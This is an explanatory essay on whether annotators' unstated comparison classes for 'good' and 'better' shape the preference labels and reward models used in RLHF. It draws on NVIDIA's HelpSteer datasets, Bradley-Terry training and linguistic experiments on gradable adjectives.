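# Shifting Comparison Classes in Human Preference Judgments for Reward Modeling

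## Preference labels and the reward models trained on them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' responses. Developers show an annotator two responses and ask which is better. They use many thousands of these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. They then train the language model to write responses that score well.

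"Good" is a gradable adjective, meaning that it admits degrees, as "tall" does. Speakers usually apply such words relative to a set of things that linguists call a comparison class. Someone who is tall for a gymnast may be short for an adult, and an explanation of photosynthesis can be good for a quick reply on a phone but too thin for a page of revision notes. Annotators asked "which response is better?" are not given a comparison class. If they supply different ones, their labels answer different questions, but the reward model learns from them as if they all answered the same one. Whether this happens, and how much it matters, is still open. No study seems to test it directly, so the case has to come from linguistics, psychology and related work on preference data.

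### One labelling task

NVIDIA has published more about its annotators' work than most developers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) includes part of the annotators' guidelines and some worked examples. One example prompt asks for a description of photosynthesis, then for the effect of light intensity on it and the ways plants have adapted. The two responses are both correct and cover much the same material. Response 1 describes the two stages of photosynthesis in numbered points, gives the location of each in the chloroplast, and covers low and high light under separate bullets. Response 2 consists of three short paragraphs.

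The annotator first rates each response separately, from 1 to 5, on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and then compares the two. Six options grade one response as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, and a seventh is "Neither response is valid". The researchers left out a tie option to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice. The annotator also writes a short justification. In the guidelines' sample answer, Response 1 is slightly better because of its style, formatting and additional facts.

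It isn't hard to construct the opposite verdict. The same guidelines penalise unnecessary verbosity, and they tell annotators to prefer the shorter answer when everything else ties. An annotator who pictures a user wanting the gist might treat the thylakoid membranes as clutter and pick Response 2. (This annotator is invented, to show the kind of disagreement at issue.)

Guidelines leave less room for this. The 2024 version put instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. For the successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) moved overall helpfulness to the top and told annotators that length should usually not count at all. But the overall helpfulness rating covers every other axis and anything else the annotator finds relevant, so annotators still do much of the weighing themselves. Under the entry on verbosity, one response can also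 count as verbose and another of the same length as succinct, depending on what the prompt led the reader to expect.

Unlike the rest of the scale, the "neither" option requires annotators to have a cut-off for what is acceptable as well as an ordering. In the 2024 example, a user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1pm in San Francisco. One response gives 8pm and the other 10pm, but the right answer is 4am or 5am the next day, depending on daylight saving. The second response is two hours closer, but the guidelines still direct annotators to reject both.

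### Choosing against rating

Lambert illustrates the two main formats in *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF. In a rating task, the annotator sees one sentence about Paris being the capital of France and gives it 4 out of 5. In a ranking task, the annotator sees "Paris." beside a longer answer that mentions the Eiffel Tower, and picks the longer one. In the rating task, the annotator has to decide what a 4 means, since nothing on the screen defines it. The pairwise choice gives the annotator at least one other response to compare with. It also makes the label depend on the option set, the responses that the annotator sees together. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives shown, and that every response on the screen may be wrong.

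The 2024 NVIDIA data contain both helpfulness ratings and preference scores for the same pairs of responses. The two mostly agree, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference score and the difference in helpfulness ratings. Yet where two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues suspect that annotators have different expectations when they rate responses one at a time than when they rank them. In their early experiments, preferences derived from ratings made poor training data for pairwise reward models. But the coarseness of a five-point scale could explain the 45.5% without any shift in expectations, since two responses can both deserve a 3 without being equally good.

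### From choices to a score

Most reward models trained on pairs use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of response A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 in favour of A gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

To train the model, developers feed it the prompt with each response in turn and get two scores. The penalty for the pair is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the score. If the model scores the chosen response 1 higher, the penalty is about 0.31, and training slightly widens the gap. If it scores the rejected response 1 higher, the penalty is about 1.31, and training narrows the gap with a push nearly three times as strong. Repeating this over the whole dataset fits the scores to the choices.

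The formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and neither does adding a different constant for each prompt, provided that annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. The learned reward therefore has no built-in threshold above which a response counts as good. Pairwise training discards annotators' views about that threshold, so a comparison class can affect the reward only by changing which response wins, how often, or by how much.

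The strength of a preference is usually lost too, because developers commonly reduce graded judgments to "chosen" and "rejected", as Lambert notes. In one exception, Wang and colleagues multiplied the training penalty by the strength of the preference, so that "much better" weighs three times as much as "slightly better". Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, rose from 91.5% to 92.7%. In that variant, an annotator's readiness to say "much" directly affects training.

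Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the Bradley-Terry formula from one set of assumptions about annotators. Each response has a single true score for its prompt. Each annotator sees that score with a personal bias added and picks the response that looks higher. The difference between the annotator's biases for the two responses is a new random draw from the same bell-shaped (logistic) distribution for every pair. A lasting disagreement about what "better" means does not obviously fit that last assumption, and the trained score may be worse as a result.

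Sparse data make this harder to average out. Sun and colleagues report that users of the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena had compared 130 language models more than 1.7 million times, so each model's score was based on over 26,000 matches. In reward modelling, a response is typically compared only once, so its score comes mostly from patterns the reward model has learned from other prompts and other annotators.

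### How training uses the score

Once the reward model is trained, the language model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This repeats with new prompts. The process does not distinguish features that annotators valued from features that were only correlated with their choices. If annotators chose longer answers more often, even for reasons unrelated to length, the reward model scores longer answers higher and the language model gradually produces longer responses.

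Newer reward models often write out an analysis before scoring responses. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), from NVIDIA, takes a conversation and two candidate responses, writes about the strengths and weaknesses of each, then gives both a helpfulness score and ranks them. The developers run it on every pair of responses to a prompt, which for sixteen responses would mean 120 comparisons. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which such generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones. But NVIDIA's model is still trained to match reference rankings and helpfulness scores drawn largely from human preference data, so the change in architecture does not resolve the labelling question.

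### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators choose the same response. It flatters them, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators agree on 80% of pairs, and each picks Response 1 half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.6. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For graded scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, in which a disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" counts far more than one between neighbouring options.

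Kappa depends heavily on whether it is computed before or after filtering. In the 2024 NVIDIA data, weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw labels, which is moderate. It rose to 0.843 after Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar labels for each task and dropped tasks where even those three lay far apart, and to 0.878 after they removed pairs whose average preference rounded to zero. The later dataset reaches 0.890, also after filtering. Wang and colleagues explain its exclusions by saying that a large disagreement suggests an overly subjective task or an annotator who missed something. Such filtering is a sensible way to get clean training data, but a bad way to find out whether annotators had different standards in mind, because disagreements caused by different standards would be among the first removed.

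Test-retest consistency is measured by showing an annotator the same pair again days or weeks later and counting how often the answer repeats. A low figure points to guessing, carelessness or a preference made up on the spot. A high figure is less informative, because two annotators can each be perfectly consistent over time while judging different things. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a conference paper on whether preference labels reflect real preferences, give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Stable but different comparison classes would produce high consistency within annotators and low agreement between them, but so would differences in taste.

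### Human labels in late 2026

Much of the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant no longer needs anyone to judge which response is better. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage. With a verifiable reward, a program compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. With a rubric, an AI judge assesses the response on each of several explicit criteria, and the results are combined into a single reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) presents rubrics as a way to extend this kind of training to open-ended tasks, though the reward then depends heavily on the judge.

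Developers still use human preferences where no such check exists. Wang and colleagues give the example of a story, whose pace and plot a program can't verify. NVIDIA's recipe in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) uses both checks and preferences. The main stage trains on 21 environments, including mathematics, code, safety and tool use, and a separate RLHF stage at the end aims to improve instruction following, robustness and general interaction quality. NVIDIA trained the reward model for that last stage on its 2025 dataset, part of the Arena votes and newly collected human preferences, and also ran it during the main stage. Anthropic, in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks. According to Lambert, nobody outside the leading companies knows the balance of human and AI feedback in their latest models.

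Shifting comparison classes, if they are a problem, affect less of reward modeling than they did in 2022, since rewards based on unit tests need no comparison class. AI judges trained on human choices can still inherit any mix of comparison classes behind those choices, and a rubric line such as "the explanation is clear" contains a gradable adjective, whose standard can also shift.

### The premises

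The hypothesis that unstated comparison classes distort reward models is a chain of six claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. Whether something counts as "good" depends on a comparison class.
2. Some of that dependence survives in "better". This is less obvious than it sounds, because "taller" seems to need no class at all: one person exceeds another in height whoever else is around. For responses, the class would have to affect the ranking itself, for instance by changing how much accuracy counts against brevity.
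3. Annotators who face a labelling question with no stated class supply different ones, either from person to person or from one item to the next.
4. The differences are large enough to show in the labels, over and above taste and error.
5. The reward model absorbs them, so that its scores reflect a blend of standards that perhaps no single annotator holds.
6. A changed labelling question, one that states the class or otherwise fixes the standard, can reduce the effect.

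## Comparison classes and what counts as "good"

Linguists agree that whether something counts as "good", "tall" or "expensive" depends on context, but they disagree about how much of that dependence is due to the comparison class. If the class alone determined what counts as "good", developers could set what annotators mean by the word just by naming a class in the labelling question.

### Degrees and standards

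Many semantic theories treat a gradable adjective as a kind of measurement. "Tall" maps a person to a height, and "expensive" maps an item to a price. Call this measurement g, and call the standard s. The positive form of an adjective A, meaning the plain word without "-er" or "more", then has a short truth condition:

"x is A" is true when g(x) ≥ s

Christopher Kennedy's *Vagueness and Grammar* (2007), a standard reference on the positive form, uses the sentence "The coffee in Rome is expensive" to show how the standard of comparison, s, can move. The sentence can be true in a conversation about the cost of living in various Italian cities and false in one comparing Rome with Chicago, even though the coffee costs the same in both.

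An older view explains this by equating the standard with the norm of a comparison class, usually its average. "Tall for a gymnast" means taller than the average gymnast, and plain "tall" works the same way, except that the class is unstated. This accounts for the coffee example, because adding Chicago's prices to the Italian ones raises the average.

Kennedy has two objections to the view that "expensive for an apartment on this street" just means "above the street's average price". The first is that borderline cases remain even when the comparison class is explicit and the prices are known. If the view were right, someone who knew the price of every apartment on the street could classify them all by calculating the average, but that person may still hesitate to call an apartment expensive if it costs slightly more than the average. The second objection is that a speaker can say that a gymnast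 is above the average height for gymnasts but still not tall for a gymnast, which would be a contradiction if "tall for a gymnast" meant "above average for a gymnast".

On Kennedy's own account, an adjective applies to an item only if the item stands out in the context on the scale the adjective measures. The comparison class helps determine what stands out, but it doesn't set the cut-off by itself. One could patch the older view by requiring a height *well* above average, but then something other than the average has to determine how far above average is enough.

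Two annotators can share a comparison class and still disagree about what is good. Both might compare a response with typical chatbot answers, but one might require it to be better than those answers by a wider margin because the user is asking about a drug dose. Naming the class in the labelling question would make annotators' standards vary less, but they could still differ.

Some gradable adjectives have less flexible standards. Kennedy separates relative adjectives such as "tall" from absolute ones such as "full" and "straight", whose standard sits at the end of the scale. A full glass has no room left in it, however full other glasses are. "Good" is relative, like "tall". "Complete", which could easily appear in annotators' guidelines, seems closer to "full", so annotators should have less room to differ over its standard, though they can still disagree about what a complete answer has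 to include.

Accounts also differ on where the comparison class enters the calculation. Bale (2011), in *Scales and comparison classes*, compares three. In one, the class is an input to the function that sets the standard. In another, it restricts what the adjective can measure, so "tall for a gymnast" has no value for anyone who isn't a gymnast. Bale's discussion supports the idea that scales and degrees derive from more basic relations between individuals, which is close to the starting point of an earlier critic of degrees.

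### Starting from classes

That critic, Klein (1980), thinks the meaning of "taller" should build on the meaning of "tall", because in a wide variety of languages the word for "taller" is the word for "tall" with something added. Degree theories instead take measurement as basic and add an unpronounced element, usually called *pos*, to get the plain adjective. In *A Semantics for Positive and Comparative Adjectives*, Klein sees no independent reason to believe in *pos* and calls it "merely a device for fixing up the semantics".

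The other complaint is that the theory is circular. Max Cresswell, the degree theorist whom Klein criticises at greatest length, defines Bill's degree of height as the set of all things exactly as tall as Bill. To pick out that set, one must already know which things are taller than which, so degrees depend on the comparisons they are meant to explain.

Klein begins with how people sort things. Someone given a set of people and the word "tall" will divide the set into those who are definitely tall, those who definitely aren't, and a group in between. The set is the comparison class. If everyone in a conversation takes Lana to be a chimpanzee, then "Lana is clever" means that Lana is among the clever chimpanzees, and leaves open how Lana would rank among people.

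Sentences about items outside the comparison class have no truth value either. Klein imagines someone saying that Bill is tall as jockeys weigh in before a race. Sam, a tall basketball player, isn't part of the conversation. If Sam counted as tall in the same sense, it would make no sense to call Bill tall, since nobody would normally apply the word to both. But it would be absurd to say that Sam isn't tall, since he is much taller than Bill. Klein therefore leaves the sentence about Sam without a truth value while Sam is out of consideration. Once somebody mentions Sam, the class may expand to include basketball players, in which case Bill no longer counts as tall.

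An example with toy blocks bears more directly on preference data. A person looks at two blocks and calls the larger one tall. Someone then adds several taller blocks, and the person now calls the same block short. Klein insists that the first answer was correct because it was true of the blocks on the table at the time. If annotators' comparison classes shift in this way, some contradictory labels in a dataset could both be correct answers to the questions the annotators thought they were answering. Klein adds, following the philosopher David Lewis, that people widen the set of things they are considering more readily than they narrow it. An annotator who has just read an expert's answer might find it hard to go back to judging by chatbot standards, though Klein offers no experiment on this.

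The class can even change within a sentence. In "Jude drank some of that, and Leo did too", both people drank the same thing, wherever the speaker points. But a shopper can point to an armchair and then a sofa, say "This is comfortable, and that is too", and mean comfortable for a chair and comfortable for a sofa. Klein uses this contrast to argue that the comparison class isn't a hidden pronoun in the sentence. The switch is a concern for labelling because it sounds so natural that an annotator could call one response good for a quick reply and the next good for a tutorial without noticing.

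Klein also uses comparison classes to define comparatives. One person is taller than another if, in some comparison class, the first counts as tall and the second as not tall. This definition needs a consistency rule that no other class in the same context reverses the pair. The rule causes no trouble for height, but "clever" mixes several abilities, and Klein allows that there may be no fact about which of two people is cleverer until the context determines which ability counts.

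### One answer, two classes

An invented case shows what the two theories have in common. A user asks a chatbot how to free a stuck sash window. The chatbot suggests running a knife along the paint line, sanding the edges and rubbing candle wax into the channels. Suppose for simplicity that answer quality runs from 0 to 10 and that this answer is a 6.

The first annotator has spent a week reading chatbot answers about household repairs, most of which rate between 3 and 5. Compared with those, the answer stands out as good. The second annotator used to restore old windows and compares the answer with what a joiner would say, which usually rates an 8 or a 9. The answer is poor by that standard, because a joiner would have mentioned that old paint may contain lead before telling anyone to sand it.

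In Kennedy's terms, the answer has a degree of 6 for both annotators, but the standard is perhaps 5.5 for the first and 8 for the second. In Klein's terms, the answer falls in the good part of one comparison class and the bad part of another, without needing a numerical degree. The labels are the same under both accounts. On a five-point scale, the first annotator might give a 4 and the second a 2, and the average of 3 would match neither annotator's judgment.

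Suppose the annotators compare this answer, a 6, with a weaker one, a 4. Both prefer the 6, since only their standards differ, so they would give the same label to a reward model trained on which response won. The joiner would prefer the 4 only if the joiner's perspective made the missing lead warning outweigh something like a clear layout.

Linguistic research strongly supports the claim that "good" depends on context, and it indicates that comparison classes contribute to this. It provides much weaker support for the claim that choices between responses depend on comparison classes.

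### How people fill in a missing class

Speakers seldom name the comparison class, but listeners seem to infer it anyway. How they do this is relevant to whether annotators would settle on the same class. If everyone infers the same class from the same words, leaving it out of the labelling question does no harm.

Tessler and Goodman (2022), in *Warm (for Winter)*, modelled the process mathematically and tested the model. They built on the Rational Speech Act framework, in which a listener interprets words by asking why a speaker would have chosen them. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) illustrates the idea with three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker says "blue" to pick out one of them with a single word. Taken literally, this leaves the two blue objects equally likely. But in the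 model, a speaker who meant the circle would say "blue" only a third of the time, because "circle" fits no other object. A speaker who meant the blue square would say "blue" half the time, because "square" is just as ambiguous. The listener therefore favours the blue square, by 60% to 40%.

Tessler and Goodman's listener has more to work out. Someone says of a basketball player, "They're tall." The listener has to infer both the player's height and the comparison class:

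L(x, c | u, k) ∝ S(u | x, c) · P(x | k) · P(c | k)

Here u is what the speaker said, k is what the listener already knows (this is a basketball player), x is the height and c is the class, either basketball players or people in general. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The inference goes like this:

1. The listener starts from the plausible heights of a basketball player, P(x | k), and from a prior expectation about which class a speaker would use, P(c | k).
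2. For each height and class, the listener imagines a speaker who can say "tall", say "short" or stay silent. S(u | x, c) is the probability of each option. The speaker favours whichever would give a hearer the most accurate idea of the height, less any cost of speaking. The imagined hearer knows the class but is unsure where the cut-off for "tall" lies.
3. The listener averages over the heights a basketball player might plausibly have. Many basketball players are tall for a person, but fewer are tall for a basketball player. So a speaker is more likely to say "tall" with people in mind.
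4. Bayes' rule turns this around. Having heard "tall", the listener raises the probability that the speaker was comparing the player with people. Having heard "short", the listener raises the probability of basketball players.

A simplified calculation shows how much each word shifts the inferred comparison class. Height is scaled so that people average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and basketball players average 0.5, as in Tessler and Goodman's illustration. The calculation ignores the cost of speaking, has the speaker choose each option in direct proportion to how informative it is, and assumes that no height lies more than three standard deviations from its class's average. The speaker then says "tall" of a basketball player with probability 0.39 if the class is people and 0.33 if it is basketball players. For "short", the probabilities are 0.28 and 0.33. If the two classes start out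 equally likely, hearing "tall" raises the probability that the class is people to 54%, and hearing "short" raises the probability that it is basketball players to 55%. These shifts are modest, but they would be larger if the speaker chose the most informative option more consistently.

In effect, the listener considers what would have been worth saying. A basketball player who is short for a person would be a surprise, so "short" probably means short for a basketball player, while "tall" means tall for a person. For a jockey this is reversed, so "tall" means tall for a jockey and "short" means short for a person.

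Tessler and Goodman compared this with a simpler listener model that leaves out the imagined speaker and uses only the conditions under which the sentence would be true. This model effectively compares the probability of a tall basketball player with that of a tall person, so it favours the wrong class in both cases. Because the two models make opposite predictions, an experiment can clearly distinguish between them.

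### The free-production experiment

The test used 90 sets of three categories, such as basketball player, golfer and jockey. Each set had a pair of opposite adjectives, which made 540 combinations of category and adjective. Tessler and Goodman recruited 837 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and kept the 750 who passed a warm-up question and a memory check. Each person saw 36 short scenes. In one, John sees a basketball player and Mary says, "They're tall." To show what they thought Mary meant, participants completed the sentence "They're tall relative to other ___" in their own words.

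After cleaning, 26,317 answers remained. In 59.7% of them, participants repeated the narrow category from the scene, such as basketball players. In another 25.2%, they gave the most common broader category, such as people. The remaining 15% were more varied. Some participants compared expensive chicken at a butcher's with other butchers' shops instead of with other meats, and several compared a bronze statue in a decoration shop with the shop's other goods.

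Participants' answers matched those predicted for a listener who imagines a speaker. For categories at either end of a scale, participants gave the narrow comparison class more often after the surprising adjective ("short" for a basketball player) than after the expected one. For categories in the middle, the choice of adjective made no detectable difference.

But this reasoning alone did not predict individual items well. When Tessler and Goodman gave the narrow and broad classes equal starting probabilities, the model explained about 14% of the variation between items. Letting those probabilities depend on how often people use each category's name raised that to 22%. Adding a preference for basic-level categories, the everyday level of "dog" as opposed to "Great Dane" or "animal", raised it to 71% without the frequency effect and 77% with it. The best model's accuracy therefore came mostly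 from people's default habits about how broad a category to use.

Annotators may not converge on the same comparison class. Dogs and trees have familiar names at familiar levels of generality, but chatbot responses have no obvious equivalent. An annotator might compare a response with other answers to the same prompt, with chatbot answers in general, or with anything a helpful person might have written, and it isn't clear which comparison people would make by default.

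The experiment provides only limited evidence about labelling. All the adjectives described physical or measurable properties such as size, price and loudness, so "good" was never tested. Participants had to fill in the blank with a class, so their answers don't show that they would have had one in mind otherwise. In pilot tests without the word "other", many named a single individual, such as a short friend. The 60-40 split pools hundreds of different items, so it doesn't measure how often two people disagreed about the same sentence.

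### Does the noun supply the class?

Tessler, Tsvilodub and colleagues, in *Informational goals, sentence structure, and comparison class inference* (2020), suspected that whether listeners take the noun in a sentence as the comparison class depends on the noun's role. In "That Great Dane is big", the noun helps the listener find the right dog. This already explains why the speaker used it, so it is weaker evidence of the comparison class. In "That's a big Great Dane", the word "that" has already identified the dog, so the speaker probably chose the noun to set the comparison and means that the dog is big for a Great Dane.

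They ran three experiments with pictures of animals and plants. In the first, 80 participants (after exclusions) saw a group of dogs and then a Great Dane that was big for a dog but average for its breed. The participants rated how well different sentences described the Great Dane. "That's a big Great Dane" scored substantially lower than "That Great Dane is big", as expected if the first sentence invites a comparison with other Great Danes.

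In the second experiment, 190 participants filled in the noun themselves. They wrote "dog" instead of "Great Dane" more often in "That's a big ___" than in "That ___ is big". Again, they seemed to avoid suggesting that the animal was big for its breed.

The third experiment measured the comparison class directly. The 200 participants saw either a mixed group of dogs or a group of Great Danes. A friend then made a remark such as "That Great Dane is big" about another Great Dane, which stood beside the friend but too far away for participants to judge its size themselves. Participants completed the sentence "It is big relative to other ___". The position of the noun had the predicted effect, but the effect was small and uncertain, with an estimate of 0.47 and a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.95. On the same regression scale, the estimate was 2.01 for the choice between "dog" and "Great Dane" and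 1.88 for the group in the picture.

That last figure is enough to reject the simple theory. People inferred different comparison classes from the same sentence depending on which animals they had just seen. With a mixed group of dogs in view, most participants took even "That's a big Great Dane" to mean big for a dog. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with the position effect. Whenever the noun moved to the end of the sentence, the adjective also modified it directly, so either change could explain the effect. They propose separating the two with sentences such as "That big Great Dane is my favorite", where the adjective modifies a noun that still serves to identify the dog.

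### What "response" supplies

The labelling question could be worded "Which response is better?" or "Which is the better response?" In the first wording, "response" mainly identifies the options. In the second, it is next to the adjective, where a noun seems to be a stronger cue to the comparison class. If the findings from the experiments with dogs applied here, annotators reading the second wording would be somewhat more likely to judge the candidates *as responses*, against their own idea of what a response is.

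Changing the word order would probably have very little effect. "Response" is a broad noun, closer to "dog" than to "Great Dane", and Tessler and colleagues found no clear effect of position for broad nouns. Even a strong cue would not settle which comparison class annotators use, because "response" covers the two texts on the screen, everything the chatbot might have written, and what an expert would have replied. A narrower noun phrase, such as "answer for a beginner", would probably have more effect. What annotators can see may matter even more, since the pictures strongly affected people's answers.

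All of this is extrapolation. The participants interpreted a friend's remark that something was "big" or "small", whereas annotators judge for themselves which response is "better". No study seems to have tested the two wordings on annotators. A cheap experiment could do so by randomly assigning annotators to one of two versions of the labelling page, with the same pairs of responses in both.

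## What the comparative "better" leaves open

Comparatives don't seem to need a standard at all. The condition for "A is tall", g(A) ≥ s, includes the cut-off s, but the one for "taller" only compares two heights:

"A is taller than B" is true when g(A) > g(B)

Switching the comparison class from gymnasts to basketball players may change whom someone considers tall, but not which of two people they consider taller. If "better" works the same way, annotators can disagree widely about what counts as a good response and still pick the same one from every pair, as the two annotators in the sash-window example did.

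In a standard comparison-class shift, the cut-off for "good" moves while the ranking stays the same. This can change ratings and how often annotators choose a "neither response is valid" option. It might also change how strongly annotators say they prefer a response, because "much better", like "much taller", needs a cut-off for how large a gap counts as "much". Five centimetres is a big difference in height between two toddlers but a trivial one between two oak trees. But the shift can't change which response annotators prefer, and most pairwise training uses only that.

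### From "taller" to "tall"

People often take "Maria is taller than Sophie" to suggest that Maria is tall, so comparatives might involve a standard after all. In *Evaluativity across adjective and construction types*, Brasoveanu and Rett (2017) tested how readily people draw this inference. Their undergraduate participants read that a detective had reported to a police chief that, for example, "Maria is taller than Sophie", and that the chief had concluded that Maria was tall. They then rated how justified the conclusion was, from −2 to 2.

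Linguists have generally held that "Maria is taller than Sophie" doesn't imply that Maria is tall, because both could be short. Yet in the first two experiments, with 90 participants after exclusions, the estimated chance of a positive rating was around 40% when the conclusion was about the first person or thing in the comparison and under 20% when it was about the second. When the detective called Maria tall without comparing her to anyone, participants almost always accepted that she was.

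Brasoveanu and Rett considered two explanations. "Taller" might itself imply "tall", or readers who know nothing else about the situation might treat Maria and Sophie as the whole comparison class, within which Maria is tall. A third experiment, with 43 participants, tested these explanations by adding another person: "Maria is taller than Sophie and Sophie is taller than Joe". Both women are now taller than somebody, so if "taller" implied "tall", participants should have called both of them tall about equally often. Instead, they accepted that Maria was tall much more readily than that Sophie was. Order of mention doesn't seem to explain this, since the difference disappeared when "as tall as" replaced "taller than". Brasoveanu and Rett therefore attribute the inference to the implied comparison class and not to the meaning of the comparative.

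They didn't test "good", but they cite 1969 work by the psychologist Herbert Clark, who used mainly "better" and "worse" and found a similar asymmetry between the first item and the second. They also describe earlier research in which children heard that Dick is shorter than Tom and taller than John. Many decided there must be two Dicks, a tall one and a short one.

None of this answers the objection, which concerns the step from a standard to a comparison. Participants used the comparison to work out a standard, and nothing in the experiments changed who was taller than whom. The finding is more relevant to what people do with a preference label once they have it. An annotator who treats the two responses on the screen as the whole comparison class may start to think of the winner as good, even when both are poor. NVIDIA's instruction to reject both wrong answers about the time in Singapore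 works against that tendency.

### The measure behind the comparison

In *Vagueness and Grammar*, Kennedy distinguishes vagueness from indeterminacy. An adjective is vague when the cut-off is unclear, and indeterminate when it is unclear which measure the speaker has in mind. For example, a "large" city can have many people or cover a lot of land. Anchorage is many times larger than San Francisco by area but has less than half as many people.

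The comparative "better" removes the cut-off s but does not specify the measure g. "A is better than B" means g(A) > g(B), so two people who use different measures for g can rank the same pair in opposite ways.

If someone says that the trip to one town is longer than the trip to another, a listener can clear up the ambiguity by asking whether they mean kilometres or hours. "Better" is harder to pin down because annotators seldom mean only accuracy or only clarity. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023) argue that even "large" can combine dimensions. Kennedy treats it as measuring either population or area, but they argue that a speaker can have both in mind, along with some way of combining them. On that view, "better" measures an overall score built from several weighted dimensions. A shift in the weights changes the score and can reverse the ranking of two items.

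Suppose response A scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for clarity, while response B scores 0.7 and 0.8. Let w be the share of the weight that an annotator gives to accuracy, with the rest going to clarity. Then

overall score of A = 0.9w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.5w

overall score of B = 0.7w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.1w

A scores higher when 0.6w > 0.4, which means the weight on accuracy, w, must be more than two thirds. An annotator who gives accuracy 80% of the weight prefers A, by 0.80 to 0.72. One who weights accuracy and clarity equally prefers B, by 0.75 to 0.65. The two annotators could still agree completely on how accurate and how clear each response is, and on how high a score a good response needs.

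Shifting the weights can reverse a preference only when each response is better at something. If A were ahead on both accuracy and clarity, it would win under any positive weights. Pairs that can reverse are probably common when both responses come from capable models, though that is a guess.

### Fact or opinion

If "better" leaves the weights open, two people can disagree about which of two things is better without either being wrong. Solt (2018), in *Multidimensionality, Subjectivity and Scales*, tested whether English speakers see such disagreements that way. The 91 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, read short dialogues in which one speaker made a comparison and the other reversed it. For example, one speaker says that John is taller than Fred, and the other says that Fred is taller. Participants decided whether only one speaker could be right or whether it was a matter of opinion.

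The dialogues covered 35 adjectives, split across four lists. Each participant saw 8 to 12 of them, mixed with 12 other disagreements. Some of those 12 were plainly factual, such as whether a judge had found Frank guilty, and others were differences of opinion.

Participants almost always treated disputes about "taller", "older" and "more expensive" as factual, and disputes about the 13 evaluative adjectives, including "good", "bad", "beautiful", "tasty" and "intelligent", as matters of opinion. The dialogue for "good" was about whose new bike was better. The dialogue for "bad" was about which of two essays was worse, which is the closest the study comes to comparing chatbot responses.

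Participants split over whether disputes involving a third group of adjectives, including "clean", "sharp" and "rough", were factual or matters of opinion. Solt suggests that they may have been imagining different situations. A shirt covered in oil stains is by any measure dirtier than one with a few smudges near the hem, so anyone who pictured such a pair would call the dispute factual. Someone who pictured two shirts with different kinds of dirt might call it a matter of opinion.

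The same could be true of chatbot responses. If one response gave the correct time in Singapore and the other didn't, most people would presumably say an annotator who preferred the incorrect response had made a mistake. Solt's dialogues gave no details about the essays or bikes, so participants had no clear-cut cases to judge. Solt allows that evaluative comparatives might have objective readings in the right context.

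The study is good evidence against treating "better" like "taller". But it measured how people classify disagreements, not how often or why they disagree. Solt also didn't vary the comparison class, so the results are equally compatible with stable differences in taste.

### Weights and judges

Solt proposes two reasons why a comparative can be open to dispute. One is that the adjective combines several dimensions and leaves their weights to the context. Imagine two shirts, one clean except for a grass stain on the sleeve and the other slightly dingy all over. Solt's answer to which is dirtier is that it depends on the type of shirt, how someone will use it and what sort of dirt matters most. In simplified form, Solt's formula for dirtiness is

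dirtiness of x = (k₁ × amount of dirt of type 1 + k₂ × amount of dirt of type 2 + …) / size of x

The context sets the weights k₁, k₂ and so on, so one person can rank the shirts differently on different occasions. When a jacket hides the grass stain, the dingy shirt looks dirtier. Without the jacket, the stain may be the first thing people notice.

The other reason is that some adjectives depend on a judge. "Tasty" describes how food strikes someone. Salt, fat and texture are grounds for that judgment, but no formula over them gives the word's meaning. Solt supports this by comparing which follow-up questions sound natural. After "Fred is healthier than Tom," one can ask "In what respect?", but after "The chili is tastier than the soup," it is more natural to ask "What makes you say that?"

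If annotators disagree because the question doesn't say how to weigh different qualities, a more specific question should bring them closer together. But stating the weights may not help much if they disagree because each person uses "better" to report their own verdict. The remaining disagreement is then closer to taste.

Solt classes "good" and "bad" as judge-dependent adjectives. Solt's formula for these adjectives gives the degree to which a particular judge, *in a particular context*, takes something to have the property. The same annotator could therefore rank two responses differently on two occasions without any change in taste.

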